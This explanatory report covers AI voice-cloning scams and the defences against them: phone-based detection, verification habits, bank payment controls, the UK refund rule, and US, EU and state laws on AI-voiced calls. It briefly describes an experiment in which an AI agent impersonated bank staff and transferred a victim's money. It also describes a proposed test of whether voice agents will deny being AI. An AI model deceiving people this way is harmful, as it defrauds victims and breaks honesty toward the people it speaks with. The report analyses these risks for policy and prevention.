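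The phone company LG Uplus checks for both scams and synthetic voices on the customer's phone during the call. GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) argues that older defenses, which examine call records before or after the conversation, miss the moment when people are most vulnerable. Using both checks makes sense because a synthetic voice alone is weak evidence of a scam.

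The accuracy of scam detection on phones is hard for outsiders to judge. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the feature is "not 100% accurate", but Google doesn't seem to have published how many scams it misses or how many legitimate calls it flags. A research prototype gives a rough idea. In *I know my data doesn’t leave my phone*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on transcripts that included 175,732 real Korean scam calls and messages, and it was right 94.23% of the time. If it had the same error rate on scams and ordinary conversations, and one call in 1,000 was a scam, about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false. A phone can reduce false alarms by ignoring calls from saved contacts and by waiting until the caller asks for something only a scammer would want.

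Scammers can also adapt their language. Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) found in *Talking Like a Phisher* that rewording scripts lowered scam classifiers' accuracy by up to 31%.

### Privacy and whether people listen

Software that follows every conversation is a privacy risk, so Google analyzes calls on the phone itself. Google says the phone doesn't store the audio or a transcript, or send them anywhere. That may not reassure people. Park and colleagues asked 30 South Koreans to try their prototype, which also ran entirely on the phone, and some still described the idea as "being wiretapped".

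Most participants were nonetheless willing to use such an app or recommend it. Those who wanted it for themselves had nearly fallen for a scam or knew someone who had been targeted. Seventeen would recommend it to people they considered vulnerable, such as their parents. Thirteen were confident they were too young to be fooled, and five of them said they wouldn't use it. A feature that is off by default may therefore miss people who wrongly think they don't need it.

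The experiment couldn't show whether warnings work. The participants heard harmless recorded conversations, partly to avoid exposing them to real scams. Android limits outside apps' ability to record calls, so an independent developer would struggle to offer this protection without help from the phone's maker.

*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings on blind and sighted people in realistic conditions, and people heeded them. But the test ended when a recorded message asked the listener to press 1, and the researchers say they can't tell whether a warning would stop someone from giving up personal details later.

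That later stage is much harder. Someone who has just answered a recording has little reason to stay on the line, but Deborah Del Mastro followed a man's orders for five hours because she believed he had her daughter. A buzz from the phone might have prompted her to call her daughter, or she might have been too frightened to risk it.

Google is in the best position to find out whether its alerts work, because it could count how often people hang up soon after one. But its privacy promise leaves it without a recording to check whether the call was really a scam. It could ask users a few days later what happened, since by then those who stayed on the line would know whether they had lost money.

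## What stops the money once the victim is convinced?

A caller who has convinced someone still has to get the money. The controls at this stage mostly work the same way whether the caller is a human or an AI, because they check the request or the payment instead of the voice. The evidence for them is uneven. Nobody seems to have tested whether family code words prevent losses, while the UK has 18 months of data on what happens when banks have to refund victims.

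### Call-backs, code words and second approvers

Calling back on a known number works against even a perfect clone. Deborah Del Mastro's ordeal ended when she phoned her daughter. The men charged in New York allegedly had a script that discouraged employees from talking to colleagues, which suggests that fraudsters see such contact as a threat. But these are individual cases, and no trial seems to have measured how much money call-backs save.

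Call-backs can also fail. In 2022 the security company Kaspersky described Fakecalls, a malicious Android app that imitated the apps of South Korean banks. When a victim phoned the bank, the app could connect the call to the criminals instead, so it is safer to call back from a different phone. It is probably more common for the scammer to keep the victim too busy to call back.

A code word lets a family check a caller without hanging up. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor at the University of Cincinnati, recommended one to Arshad. Hyun studies how familiar-sounding voices make people less wary, so the advice is an expert's judgment rather than a tested result. A terrified parent may forget to ask for the word, and a caller who plays a few seconds of sobbing and then takes over the conversation leaves no chance to ask.

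A question about a shared memory can serve the same purpose. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. But the executive already had doubts, and many victims don't.

Companies can require a second person to approve large transfers, but this helps only if that person checks the request independently instead of accepting a colleague's word that the chief executive called. In the UK, losses to fraudsters posing as chief executives or other senior managers fell 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million across 197 cases, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Better company controls may have contributed, but the figures don't show which victims required a second approval. Prevention matters especially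 for companies because victims got back only 20% of these losses, compared with 80% for scams in which the caller posed as bank staff or police.

### Voice as a bank password

Some banks verify customers by comparing their voice with a stored "voiceprint". A criminal with a clone of a customer's voice can attack this system without deceiving the customer. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. Later that year Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported a method that fooled voice authentication up to 99% of the time within six attempts.

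When OpenAI announced Voice Engine in 2024, it urged banks to phase out voice authentication. Banks have been slow to do so. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint for moving large sums. There seems to be no public count of how many do.

UK figures don't show a surge in thefts by this route. Telephone banking losses in 2025 were the lowest UK Finance has reported, though much of that may be because customers have moved to banking apps. Replacing the voiceprint with a one-time passcode removes one weakness, but criminals often persuade customers to read the code out.

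### Name checks, warnings and delays

Since 2020, UK banks have been introducing a name check called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer enters a recipient's name and account details, the system compares the name with the one on the receiving account and shows the customer the result before they pay. The check now covers over 99% of transactions on the country's two main bank transfer systems, according to FF News' *Anti-Fraud Tool Confirmation of Payee Expanded to Hundreds of More Firms*.

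Checking the payee's name against the name on the account can expose a fake bank employee who tells a customer to move savings into a "safe account" in the customer's own name. The check is much less useful against a fake kidnapping, because the parent expects to pay a stranger. A caller can also give the real name of a "mule", someone whose account criminals use to receive money, and invent a reason for paying that person.

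The published results are before-and-after comparisons from organizations that promote the check. *Shaping payments in Australia*, from the UK payments operator Pay.UK, credits the check with a 59% drop in claims about payments to the wrong account and 20% to 40% lower losses from some types of fraud. Finextra's *What Australia’s Confirmation of Payee means for the future of fraud prevention* quotes a claim that UK investment scams have fallen 30% since 2020. That depends on the years compared, because UK Finance's figure for investment scam losses doubled from £109.4 million in 2020 to £221.5 million in 2025.

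Bank and police impersonation scams fell from 29,406 cases and £137.3 million in losses in 2021 to 6,016 cases and £55.5 million in 2025, according to UK Finance. Voice cloning became cheap during those years, so other changes outweighed any help it gave the scammers. UK Finance thinks publicity campaigns and payment warnings probably caused the decline. But the average loss per case nearly doubled, from about £4,700 to £9,200. The controls may be stopping the less convincing callers, or criminals may be choosing richer targets.

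Scams that start with a call or text also fell as a share of UK losses, from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025. Some of that fall comes from poorer records, because the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4% to 24%. Among losses with a known origin, the phone and text share fell less, from about 47% to 37%.

It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed. FF News' *Banks’ Scam Warnings Failing to Stop Customers from Taking Risks* reports a survey of 2,000 UK adults that found customers overlook the warnings. Tunic Pay, which commissioned the survey, sells fraud prevention to banks and so had an interest in that finding, while banks have an interest in the opposite.

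Delaying a payment gives the victim time away from the caller. Since October 30, 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate* (2024), the bank must tell the customer about the delay and how to unblock the payment, and must cover any resulting interest or late fees. There seem to be no published figures on how often banks use this power or how many customers change their minds.

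Bank employees told the consultancy Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly to "break the spell". UK branches have a formal procedure for this, in which staff who suspect a scam call the police. In April 2025, one branch called about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and come back for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. UK Finance counts 12,034 such emergency calls in 2025 and £58.8 million saved, assuming the customers would otherwise have lost the money. A phone scammer can avoid the branch by telling the victim to use the bank's app.

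Some victims refuse to believe their bank when it warns them about a scam. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict a person's transfers for up to 30 days if the police reasonably believe that the person is about to pay a scammer. Few other countries have tried this. It protects people who would otherwise insist on paying, but it also lets the police overrule adults' decisions about their own money.

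### The UK's refund rule

Since October 7, 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to refund most people who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms each pay half the refund. Making the receiving firm pay was the bigger change, because it gave every firm a reason to look for money mules among its customers.

The regulator set the maximum refund at £85,000 per claim. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* says parts of the banking industry had objected to a planned limit of £415,000. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were particularly careless, unless they consider the customer vulnerable. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes card payments, transfers abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. It would therefore not have covered Del Mastro's payments to Mexico or a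 large company's loss to a fake chief executive.

The regulator hired Frontier Economics to study the rule's first year. Frontier's *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses from scams that took place after the rule began were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. The pattern across firms suggests that the rule contributed. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and couldn't isolate the rule's effect.

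UK Finance reports the opposite trend, with losses up 19% in 2025. It counts claims when firms close them, whereas Frontier counts scams when they happen. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were for earlier scams. But for a fair comparison, Frontier counted only losses that victims reported within six months. If criminals switched to slower scams after the rule began, some of the apparent fall would be losses that victims hadn't yet reported.

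Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), puts the figure higher, at 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, because it excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Most of the refunded money comes from the firms, since the sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims.

Frontier subtracted £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs to firms from the £73 million, for a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. A second, less certain estimate included losses to scams involving transfers abroad, which the rule doesn't cover and which had grown by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that growth, and scams not yet reported had fallen like the others, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The PSR announced only the first estimate and attributed the £73 million fall to the policy more firmly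 than Frontier had. Frontier still thinks the rule probably has a net benefit, because fraud might have grown without it.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

Critics of the rule predicted that people who expected a refund would take less care. The PSR says there is no sign of this and points out that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. The low rejection rate is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used the standard to reject over a quarter of its cases, while others never used it.

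A better reason to doubt the prediction is that many people don't know about the rule, and they can't become careless because of a protection they haven't heard of. In the PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* (2025), 71% of victims said they were unaware of the rule and 49% had not tried to get a refund. But the PSR wants more victims to know their rights, and the first year can't show how people will behave once they know about the rule.

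Carelessness also seems more likely in some scams than others. Someone buying a suspiciously cheap phone might take a chance if the bank will cover the loss, but a mother who thinks her daughter has been kidnapped isn't thinking about refunds. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams such as fake sales. Less caution could explain the rise, but so could criminals asking for several small payments instead of one large one, which Frontier found some evidence of.

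False claims by customers appear rare. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value as false, though a few suspect more fraud than they can prove.

The other objection is that customers eventually pay for the refunds. Firms' total refund bill didn't change, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate. If firms passed on all their other new costs, customers would pay about £1 a year per UK adult. Extra checks may be a larger burden for people who often send money abroad or buy cryptocurrency, and firms might stop serving customers they consider risky. Frontier found no clear evidence of serious harm to the market in the first year, but one firm's refund bill rose by 2.6% of its revenue.

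UK banks object that they alone have to pay, although most scams start on online platforms or by phone. The regulator planned to start consulting on the rules in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

### Who pays in other countries

Singapore and Australia have brought phone companies into their schemes. The table shows what would usually happen if a fake bank employee phoned a customer and persuaded them to transfer their savings.

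| Country | Who bears the loss | Could a phone company have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The two banks, up to the limit | No |
| Singapore | The customer | Not for this scam |
| Australia | The customer, unless a company broke its duties | Yes |
| United States | The customer, in most cases | No |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers thefts in which a fake message leads the victim to a fake website that collects their bank login. If the bank failed in its duties, such as sending transaction alerts, it pays for the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter scam texts properly, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. As introduced, the framework excludes cases in which victims made the payment themselves or gave away their login details on a call, so it does little about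 voice fraud.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, allows the government to impose duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. Victims can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties. This addresses the UK banks' complaint, but an Australian victim may have to show which company failed and how, whereas a UK victim can claim from their own bank.

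Under US law, a customer's protection depends on who makes the transfer. When someone else moves the money without permission, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits the customer's loss, to as little as $50 if they report it quickly. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said this includes cases in which a scammer tricks the customer into revealing their login details and then uses them to make the transfer. The law generally doesn't protect customers who were tricked into sending the money themselves.

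Two almost identical calls can therefore leave the victim with different chances of a refund. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the agent posing as "John from Bank of America" logged in and sent the money itself, so a real victim would have had a good claim to a refund. If the agent had talked the victim into making the same transfer, the victim would probably have had no claim. The scammer gets the same amount either way, but the bank has a stronger financial reason to block a suspicious login than to question a customer's own payment. Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, is a partial exception because it has required its members to refund some impostor scams since 2023.

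Federal agencies have begun to discuss payment fraud together. In May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a roundtable with companies on preventing fraud and sharing data, Banking Dive reported. The Payment Fraud and Scams Working Group first met that July. Attendees included the Treasury secretary, the heads of the FTC and FCC, and leaders of social media and phone companies, according to *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026). Carr, who chairs the FCC, described a discussion of how the government could detect and prevent scams but didn't mention any proposal to change who bears the losses.

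## What have laws against AI-voiced calls achieved?

US law now clearly requires consent for most calls in an AI voice, which restrains businesses and campaigns that operate openly. The government has collected very little money from people who ignore it. A proposal to make AI callers identify themselves as AI has been pending at the FCC since August 2024. The European Union has required this only since August 2026, so there is hardly any evidence of how well it works.

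### How a 1991 law came to cover AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids calls to mobile phones that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. It sets a similar rule for home landlines, with more exceptions. Congress did not define "artificial", so it could be argued that software able to hold a conversation was equivalent to a live employee and that its calls needed no consent.

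In November 2023 the FCC asked for views on the question. Twenty-six state attorneys general urged it to treat every AI-generated voice as artificial, and nobody who replied disagreed. The FCC adopted its ruling on February 2, 2024, 12 days after the fake Biden calls. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) reasons as follows:

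1. The TCPA restricts any call that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice.
2. A cloned or computer-generated voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words.
3. A caller who wants to use one therefore needs the recipient's consent first.
4. Having a human operator on the line doesn't remove that duty. The FCC had already decided this in 2020 about "soundboards", which let an operator hold a conversation by choosing recorded clips to play.

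FCC rules require written consent for sales calls but only clear agreement for other calls. The caller must state at the start who is responsible for the call, and a sales message must offer a way to stop further calls.

*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's alert, pointed out that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal if the caller follows the rules for artificial voices. The FCC (2024) therefore overstated its decision when it announced in a headline that the ruling had made these voices illegal in robocalls. According to another firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2024), the ruling also doesn't require consent for using AI to write text. For example, a telemarketer who reads a chatbot's script aloud is not using an artificial voice.

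The FCC can fine a caller who breaks the rule, and state attorneys general and recipients of the call can sue. *After McLaughlin v. McKesson* (Tifft, 2025) gives the damages as $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. Recipients don't have to show a financial loss. At the basic rate, successful claims over all 9,581 fake Biden calls would have come to about $4.8 million, but only three voters sued.

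### Calls that may fall outside the ruling

The ruling applies differently to the four uses of synthetic voices.

| Use | Does the caller need consent? |
|---|---|
| Recorded message in a cloned voice | Yes |
| Human caller with live voice conversion | Unclear |
| Agent with a generic voice | Yes |
| Agent with a cloned voice | Yes |

Live voice conversion is the difficult case because a person is speaking and the software only changes how they sound, so the FCC's main reason for calling AI voices artificial doesn't apply. But the ruling also covers technology that copies a real person's voice "to make it appear as though that person is speaking on the call". Inside Global Tech (2024) interprets the ruling as applying even when a live agent controls the voice.

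A defendant would reply that the soundboard decision concerned operators who pressed buttons to play someone else's recorded words, whereas a person using voice conversion supplies every word and pause. No court seems to have settled the question.

It can also matter when the artificial voice starts. In January 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed a case against the Republican National Committee over a text message with an attached video that the recipient had to choose to play. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports the court's view that the relevant parts of the TCPA regulate only how someone makes or initiates a call. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a similar result from October 2025. The judge found no violation in a case where a live operator had called a man and talked to him, and a recording played only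 when the operator tried to transfer the call.

If other courts agree, a scammer could start a call in their own voice and play a cloned clip a minute later without violating the TCPA. The man who called Deborah Del Mastro did roughly that. He would gain little from the gap, because extortion is a serious crime anyway, but the 2024 ruling might add nothing to the charges against him.

Office landlines are another gap in the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that businesses get protection mainly on their mobile phones. A scammer who uses an AI voice to impersonate a chief executive and calls the accounts department on a landline would probably not break the consent rule, though the theft would still be a crime. The TCPA also does not cover calls that a business receives, so a restaurant can let a voice agent answer the phone without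 asking permission.

### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

In June 2025 the Supreme Court weakened the FCC's rulings on what the TCPA means. In McLaughlin v. McKesson, a medical practice had sued over unwanted faxed advertisements. While the case was under way, the FCC decided that online fax services did not count as fax machines, and the lower courts treated that decision as binding. The Supreme Court held that a district court must interpret the law for itself, respecting the agency's view without being bound by it.

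The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025) lists the AI ruling among the FCC orders that defendants can now challenge. Courts have already rejected another, a 2012 rule requiring written consent for recorded sales calls. The TCPA requires only "prior express consent", and early in 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, held that spoken consent is enough. According to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026), the customer in that case had claimed $36,000 from a pest control company for himself and millions more for other customers. JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* reports that a federal court in Maryland took the same view in March 2026.

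These decisions make it easier for companies to sell by voice agent. A customer who says "sure, call me" in a shop may have consented, and those courts no longer require a signed form. A customer who never said it may also find that harder to prove.

The AI ruling looks safer than the written-consent rule, which failed because the statute doesn't mention writing. The statute does use the word "artificial", which describes a computer-generated voice without much strain. Six months before the FCC acted, the Ninth Circuit had described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". That was a passing remark in a case about text messages, so it doesn't bind other judges, but it shows that a court can reach the FCC's conclusion on its own. No published decision seems to have held that an AI voice is not artificial. Judges would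 find it easiest to depart from the FCC's reading in cases about voice conversion, which are also the cases where plaintiffs would most need it.

A plaintiff still has to show that the voice was artificial. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* describes a case against an insurance company in which the recipient complained of a voice that sounded "unnaturally perfect". The judge found this enough to let the case continue, a much lower standard than proof at trial. As voice agents improve, fewer people will hear such clues. Once a lawsuit is under way, a court can make an ordinary company hand over records that would show whether the voice was artificial, but a fraudster may have kept no records or may be impossible to find.

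### Fines imposed and money collected

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against phone companies that had argued the FCC's procedure for issuing fines was unconstitutional because it involved no jury. The Court reasoned that an FCC fine is not a debt until the recipient agrees to pay or the government wins in court, which also makes the fines weak.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC may issue a fine without a jury because the fine is not binding. It accrues no interest, and ignoring it carries no penalty. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the whole case again, to a jury if the defendant wants one. The FCC's findings have no legal weight at that trial.

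The companies in that case, AT&T and Verizon, had paid their fines under protest, a total of about $104 million for mishandling customers' location data. They said no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". Someone who makes illegal calls from a rented office has no relationship with the regulator to protect. The decision may also encourage respectable companies to refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues.

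The Justice Department actively pursued two of the nine robocall cases that the FCC referred to it between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Steve Kramer's case became the tenth referral in December 2024, and the government has until about the end of September 2029 to sue him.

| Who | Penalty | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer, fake Biden calls | $6 million | Unpaid |
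| John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, recorded calls to discourage voters in 2020 | $5.1 million | Unpaid when the FCC referred the case in July 2023 |
| An Idaho resident, thousands of spoofed robocalls | $9.9 million | Government accounts differ |
| A company that helped place billions of illegal robocalls | $10 million | Suspended because it couldn't pay |
| Lingo Telecom, wrong caller ID grades | $1 million | Lingo agreed to pay |

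The Congressional Research Service writes that the Justice Department "recovered" the $9.9 million in 2024, but the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) says that neither the FCC nor the attorney general collected any penalties or criminal fines that year under the section of law that covers robocalls and spoofing. Most likely, the department won a judgment but the man had not paid. Lingo's $1 million may not contradict the FCC's report, because Lingo had broken the separate rules on signing calls. The total collected under the robocall and spoofing section was also zero in 2023.

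The one company in the table that agreed to pay was a working phone company that needed the FCC's permission to stay in business. The cases are few and selective, but they fit the pattern in the location-data case. Fines work on firms with assets and a license to lose, which is an argument for aiming them at the companies that carry the calls or supply the voices.

Collection is even harder when the callers are abroad. About 90% of all robocalls, including lawful ones, appear to start inside the United States, but research cited by the Congressional Research Service found that "a significant proportion, if not the majority" of illegal robocalls come from abroad. Since 2024 the FCC has tried publicly naming persistent groups, starting with a network it calls Royal Tiger, so that foreign regulators can recognize them. Naming a group may cut it off from some business partners, but it doesn't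 bring the callers into a US court.

The ruling also did not outlaw anything that a typical scammer had been free to do, because stealing money by pretending to be a bank was already a crime, with or without an artificial voice. It does make a case simpler to prove, since an enforcer has to show that the call used an AI voice without consent, but not what the caller intended. That could have helped against Kramer, whose criminal trial became an argument about election law. Enforcers still have to find the caller and then the money.

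The Club for Growth's request for a waiver suggests that the rule restricts honest callers more than dishonest ones. The group said AI-voiced calls would help campaigns reach people in more languages and make polls more accurate. Swenson (2026) quotes an elections expert, Tim Harper, in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, who saw "a huge opportunity for abuse" in a waiver so close to the vote. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed the request as pending on October 20, two weeks before the election.

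### The disclosure rule that stalled

People can consent to automated calls and still not know when they are talking to an AI. Someone who agreed years ago to automated calls from a pharmacy may now get a voice that chats like an employee. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), an August proposal with the same title as the agency's February ruling, would require callers to disclose AI when they ask for consent and again at the start of every call in an AI-generated voice.

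The FCC asked whether a special tone or an on-screen icon could notify people instead of words. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls from a company while still accepting its other recorded messages. A harder question was how to treat consents that companies had already collected. Asking millions of customers again would be expensive, but exempting old consents would leave many people without the first notice.

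The proposal exempts people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls, provided they aren't advertising anything. Without an exemption, a man who has lost his voice to illness might technically need his sister's consent before calling her mobile with a clone of his voice. The FCC asked how to prevent scammers from abusing the exemption.

Comments closed in October 2024, and there is no sign that the FCC has adopted the rule. It has since turned to making the TCPA less burdensome. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* describes the FCC's October 2025 proposal to simplify or delete several older requirements. The summary of the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for its meeting on September 30, 2026, is mostly about how people withdraw consent and doesn't mention AI disclosure.

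One part of that draft still matters for impostor scams. Banks can already send automated fraud alerts to a customer's mobile without consent, but only to a number the customer gave them. The draft would let them use numbers from other reliable sources, such as a family member on the same account. Banks and consumer groups supported the change because a quick alert can stop a theft. But it would also mean more genuine, uninvited calls in artificial voices about suspicious account activity, and fake bank calls begin the same way.

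Two bills on AI-generated calls and messages were still pending in Congress in May 2026. H.R. 1027 would require robocallers to say when they use AI to imitate a human, and would raise the penalties for some TCPA violations. H.R. 334 would write authority over AI-generated messages into the statute, which would protect the FCC's ruling from judges who read "artificial" differently.

### The FTC's rule on impersonation

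The FTC targets the deception rather than the use of an AI voice. Since April 2024, its impersonation rule has forbidden anyone to pose as a business or a government agency. The FTC could already sue impostors for deception, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision had taken away its main way of getting money back for victims. When someone breaks a formal rule, the FTC can ask a court for refunds and for penalties, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation.

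The rule covers a fake bank employee whether the caller is a person, a recording or a voice agent, regardless of consent or how the call began. It therefore covers a fake bank employee who uses live voice conversion, even though the TCPA may not. It doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be somebody's grandson, because it applies only to impersonating a business or a government agency.

In February 2024 the FTC proposed to close that gap by extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals. It also proposed to hold companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for illegal impersonation. This second provision could have made a voice-cloning company liable if it kept serving an obvious scammer.

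Much would depend on what gives a company "reason to know". A company that ignores ten complaints about the same account surely has reason to know. One that sells voice clones to anyone who ticks a box could say it knew nothing about a particular customer, though critics would answer that it had deliberately avoided finding out. A strict reading might push companies to compare voices and check identities, but also give them a reason to turn away small customers they can't easily vet.

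Neither addition seems to have become final, and the FTC's summaries of its 2025 cases under the existing rule don't mention synthetic voices. No public case seems to have followed the Consumer Federation of America's complaint about Speechify either. The FTC could still sue a voice company under its general power over unfair practices, but without the proposed rule, which would have named the offense, it would have to argue from broad principles.

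### What states and the European Union require

Some states have gone further than the federal government. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a right over the use of their own voice. It also makes a company liable for offering a tool whose main purpose is to copy people's voices or likenesses without permission. Most commercial cloning services could argue that their tools have many legitimate uses. New Hampshire responded to the Biden calls by making it a felony to use a deepfake to harm the person it imitates, whether or not that person is a candidate.

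Other laws concentrate on telling people that they are hearing AI.

| Law | What it requires | Since |
|---|---|---|
| California's robocall law | A recorded message must say if its voice is AI-generated | January 2025 |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | A business must admit to using AI if a customer clearly asks | May 2024, amended in 2025 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers must put hidden marks in synthetic audio | Due in August 2026 |
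| EU AI Act | AI systems must identify themselves, and makers must mark synthetic audio | August 2026 |

These laws have gaps. California's robocall law refers to prerecorded messages, so it may not cover a voice agent that composes each sentence during the call. Utah's general rule applies only if the customer is suspicious enough to ask whether the caller is an AI. The National Law Review notes that many states already make telemarketers give their name and their company's within the first 10 to 30 seconds. An AI notice would fit easily into that introduction.

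State rules may not last. In December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025). Its effect on state laws about phone calls would depend on how broadly the FCC defines a conflict.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build a system to talk to people must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Companies whose models generate speech must mark the audio in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

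Together, these duties cover a person speaking through voice conversion, a use that the TCPA may miss. The first duty doesn't apply because the speaker isn't an AI system, but the converted voice must carry a mark, and an imitation of a real person must be disclosed. The marking duty also covers open-weight models, though a user who downloads one may be able to remove the part that adds the mark.

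The duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment that summer gave makers of generative systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. It is too early to judge the results.

### Do disclosure duties bind only the honest?

Legitimate callers such as clinics will disclose that they use a voice agent, but scammers generally won't. Disclosure may fail even when a scammer complies. A voice agent could say "I'm your bank's automated assistant" and then ask for a security code. That greeting would satisfy a simple AI-disclosure rule, and many customers expect a bank to use software, as one participant in Bhatti and colleagues' experiment did.

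Supporters answer that when scammers don't disclose an artificial voice, enforcers have an easier case, because they would have to prove only that the voice was artificial and that nobody said so. The civil suit against Kramer supports this a little, since one of the laws he broke requires only that recorded political messages name their sponsor. But he didn't defend the case, so it doesn't show how easy a contested one would be to win.

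In the United States, most of that advantage already exists. An AI scam call to a mobile phone breaks the TCPA because the victim never consented, and it breaks the FCC's identification rule because the caller lies about who is responsible for the call. A third simple violation would add little when the government can't bring a case because the caller is overseas, or can't collect because the money is gone. Requiring disclosure would add more where the caller has consent. A company that uses a synthetic voice called "Emma" to sell insurance to its existing customers may be breaking no federal rule on artificial voices today, even if those customers think Emma is a person.

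The argument for disclosure duties is stronger when they fall on suppliers. If a company that hosts voice agents has to build in the announcement, and its customers can't switch it off, even dishonest customers' calls will include it. A fake grandson who begins by announcing that he is an AI will fool few people. A fake bank might still succeed, for the reason given above, and a group running its own software would leave the announcement out. Such a rule would therefore protect people better against fake relatives than against fake banks, and only when the scammers use hosted services.

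Regulators could test whether the EU's version has this effect without waiting for a fraud case. They could open ordinary accounts with voice-agent companies, instruct the agents to deny being AI, and count how many do.

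## What carries over from phone calls to other things AI agents can do?

A voice agent is one kind of AI agent, a system that plans a task and carries it out with little supervision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives making phone calls and buying goods online as examples of what agents do. Agents also send messages, open accounts and operate other software. Most phone calls have to cross a network of registered companies that keep records, but much of this other activity doesn't.

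### Calls compared with other actions

| Action | Is there a regulated network to pass through? | Can anyone identify the operator? | Is harm visible and reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Yes, except on messaging apps | Often, through phone companies' records | Victims often notice late, and transfers are hard to recover |
| Message | For texts, but not for email or apps | The service knows the account, but not always the person | Much as for calls, but a written copy remains |
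| Purchase | For the payment, but not for the visit to the store's website | The bank knows the cardholder, who may be the victim | The charge appears on a statement, and the bank can often refund it |
| Opening an account | Mainly at banks and similar firms | Only if the firm checks identity | Often hidden until someone misuses the account |
| Using software | Usually not | The owner sees a login or an internet address | Often hidden, and nobody can recall copied data |

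A capable person could attempt any of the actions in the table with an open-weight model. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Honest and harmful uses of each action can also look alike. An agent that opens 20 email accounts may be working for a company with 20 new employees or for a scammer.

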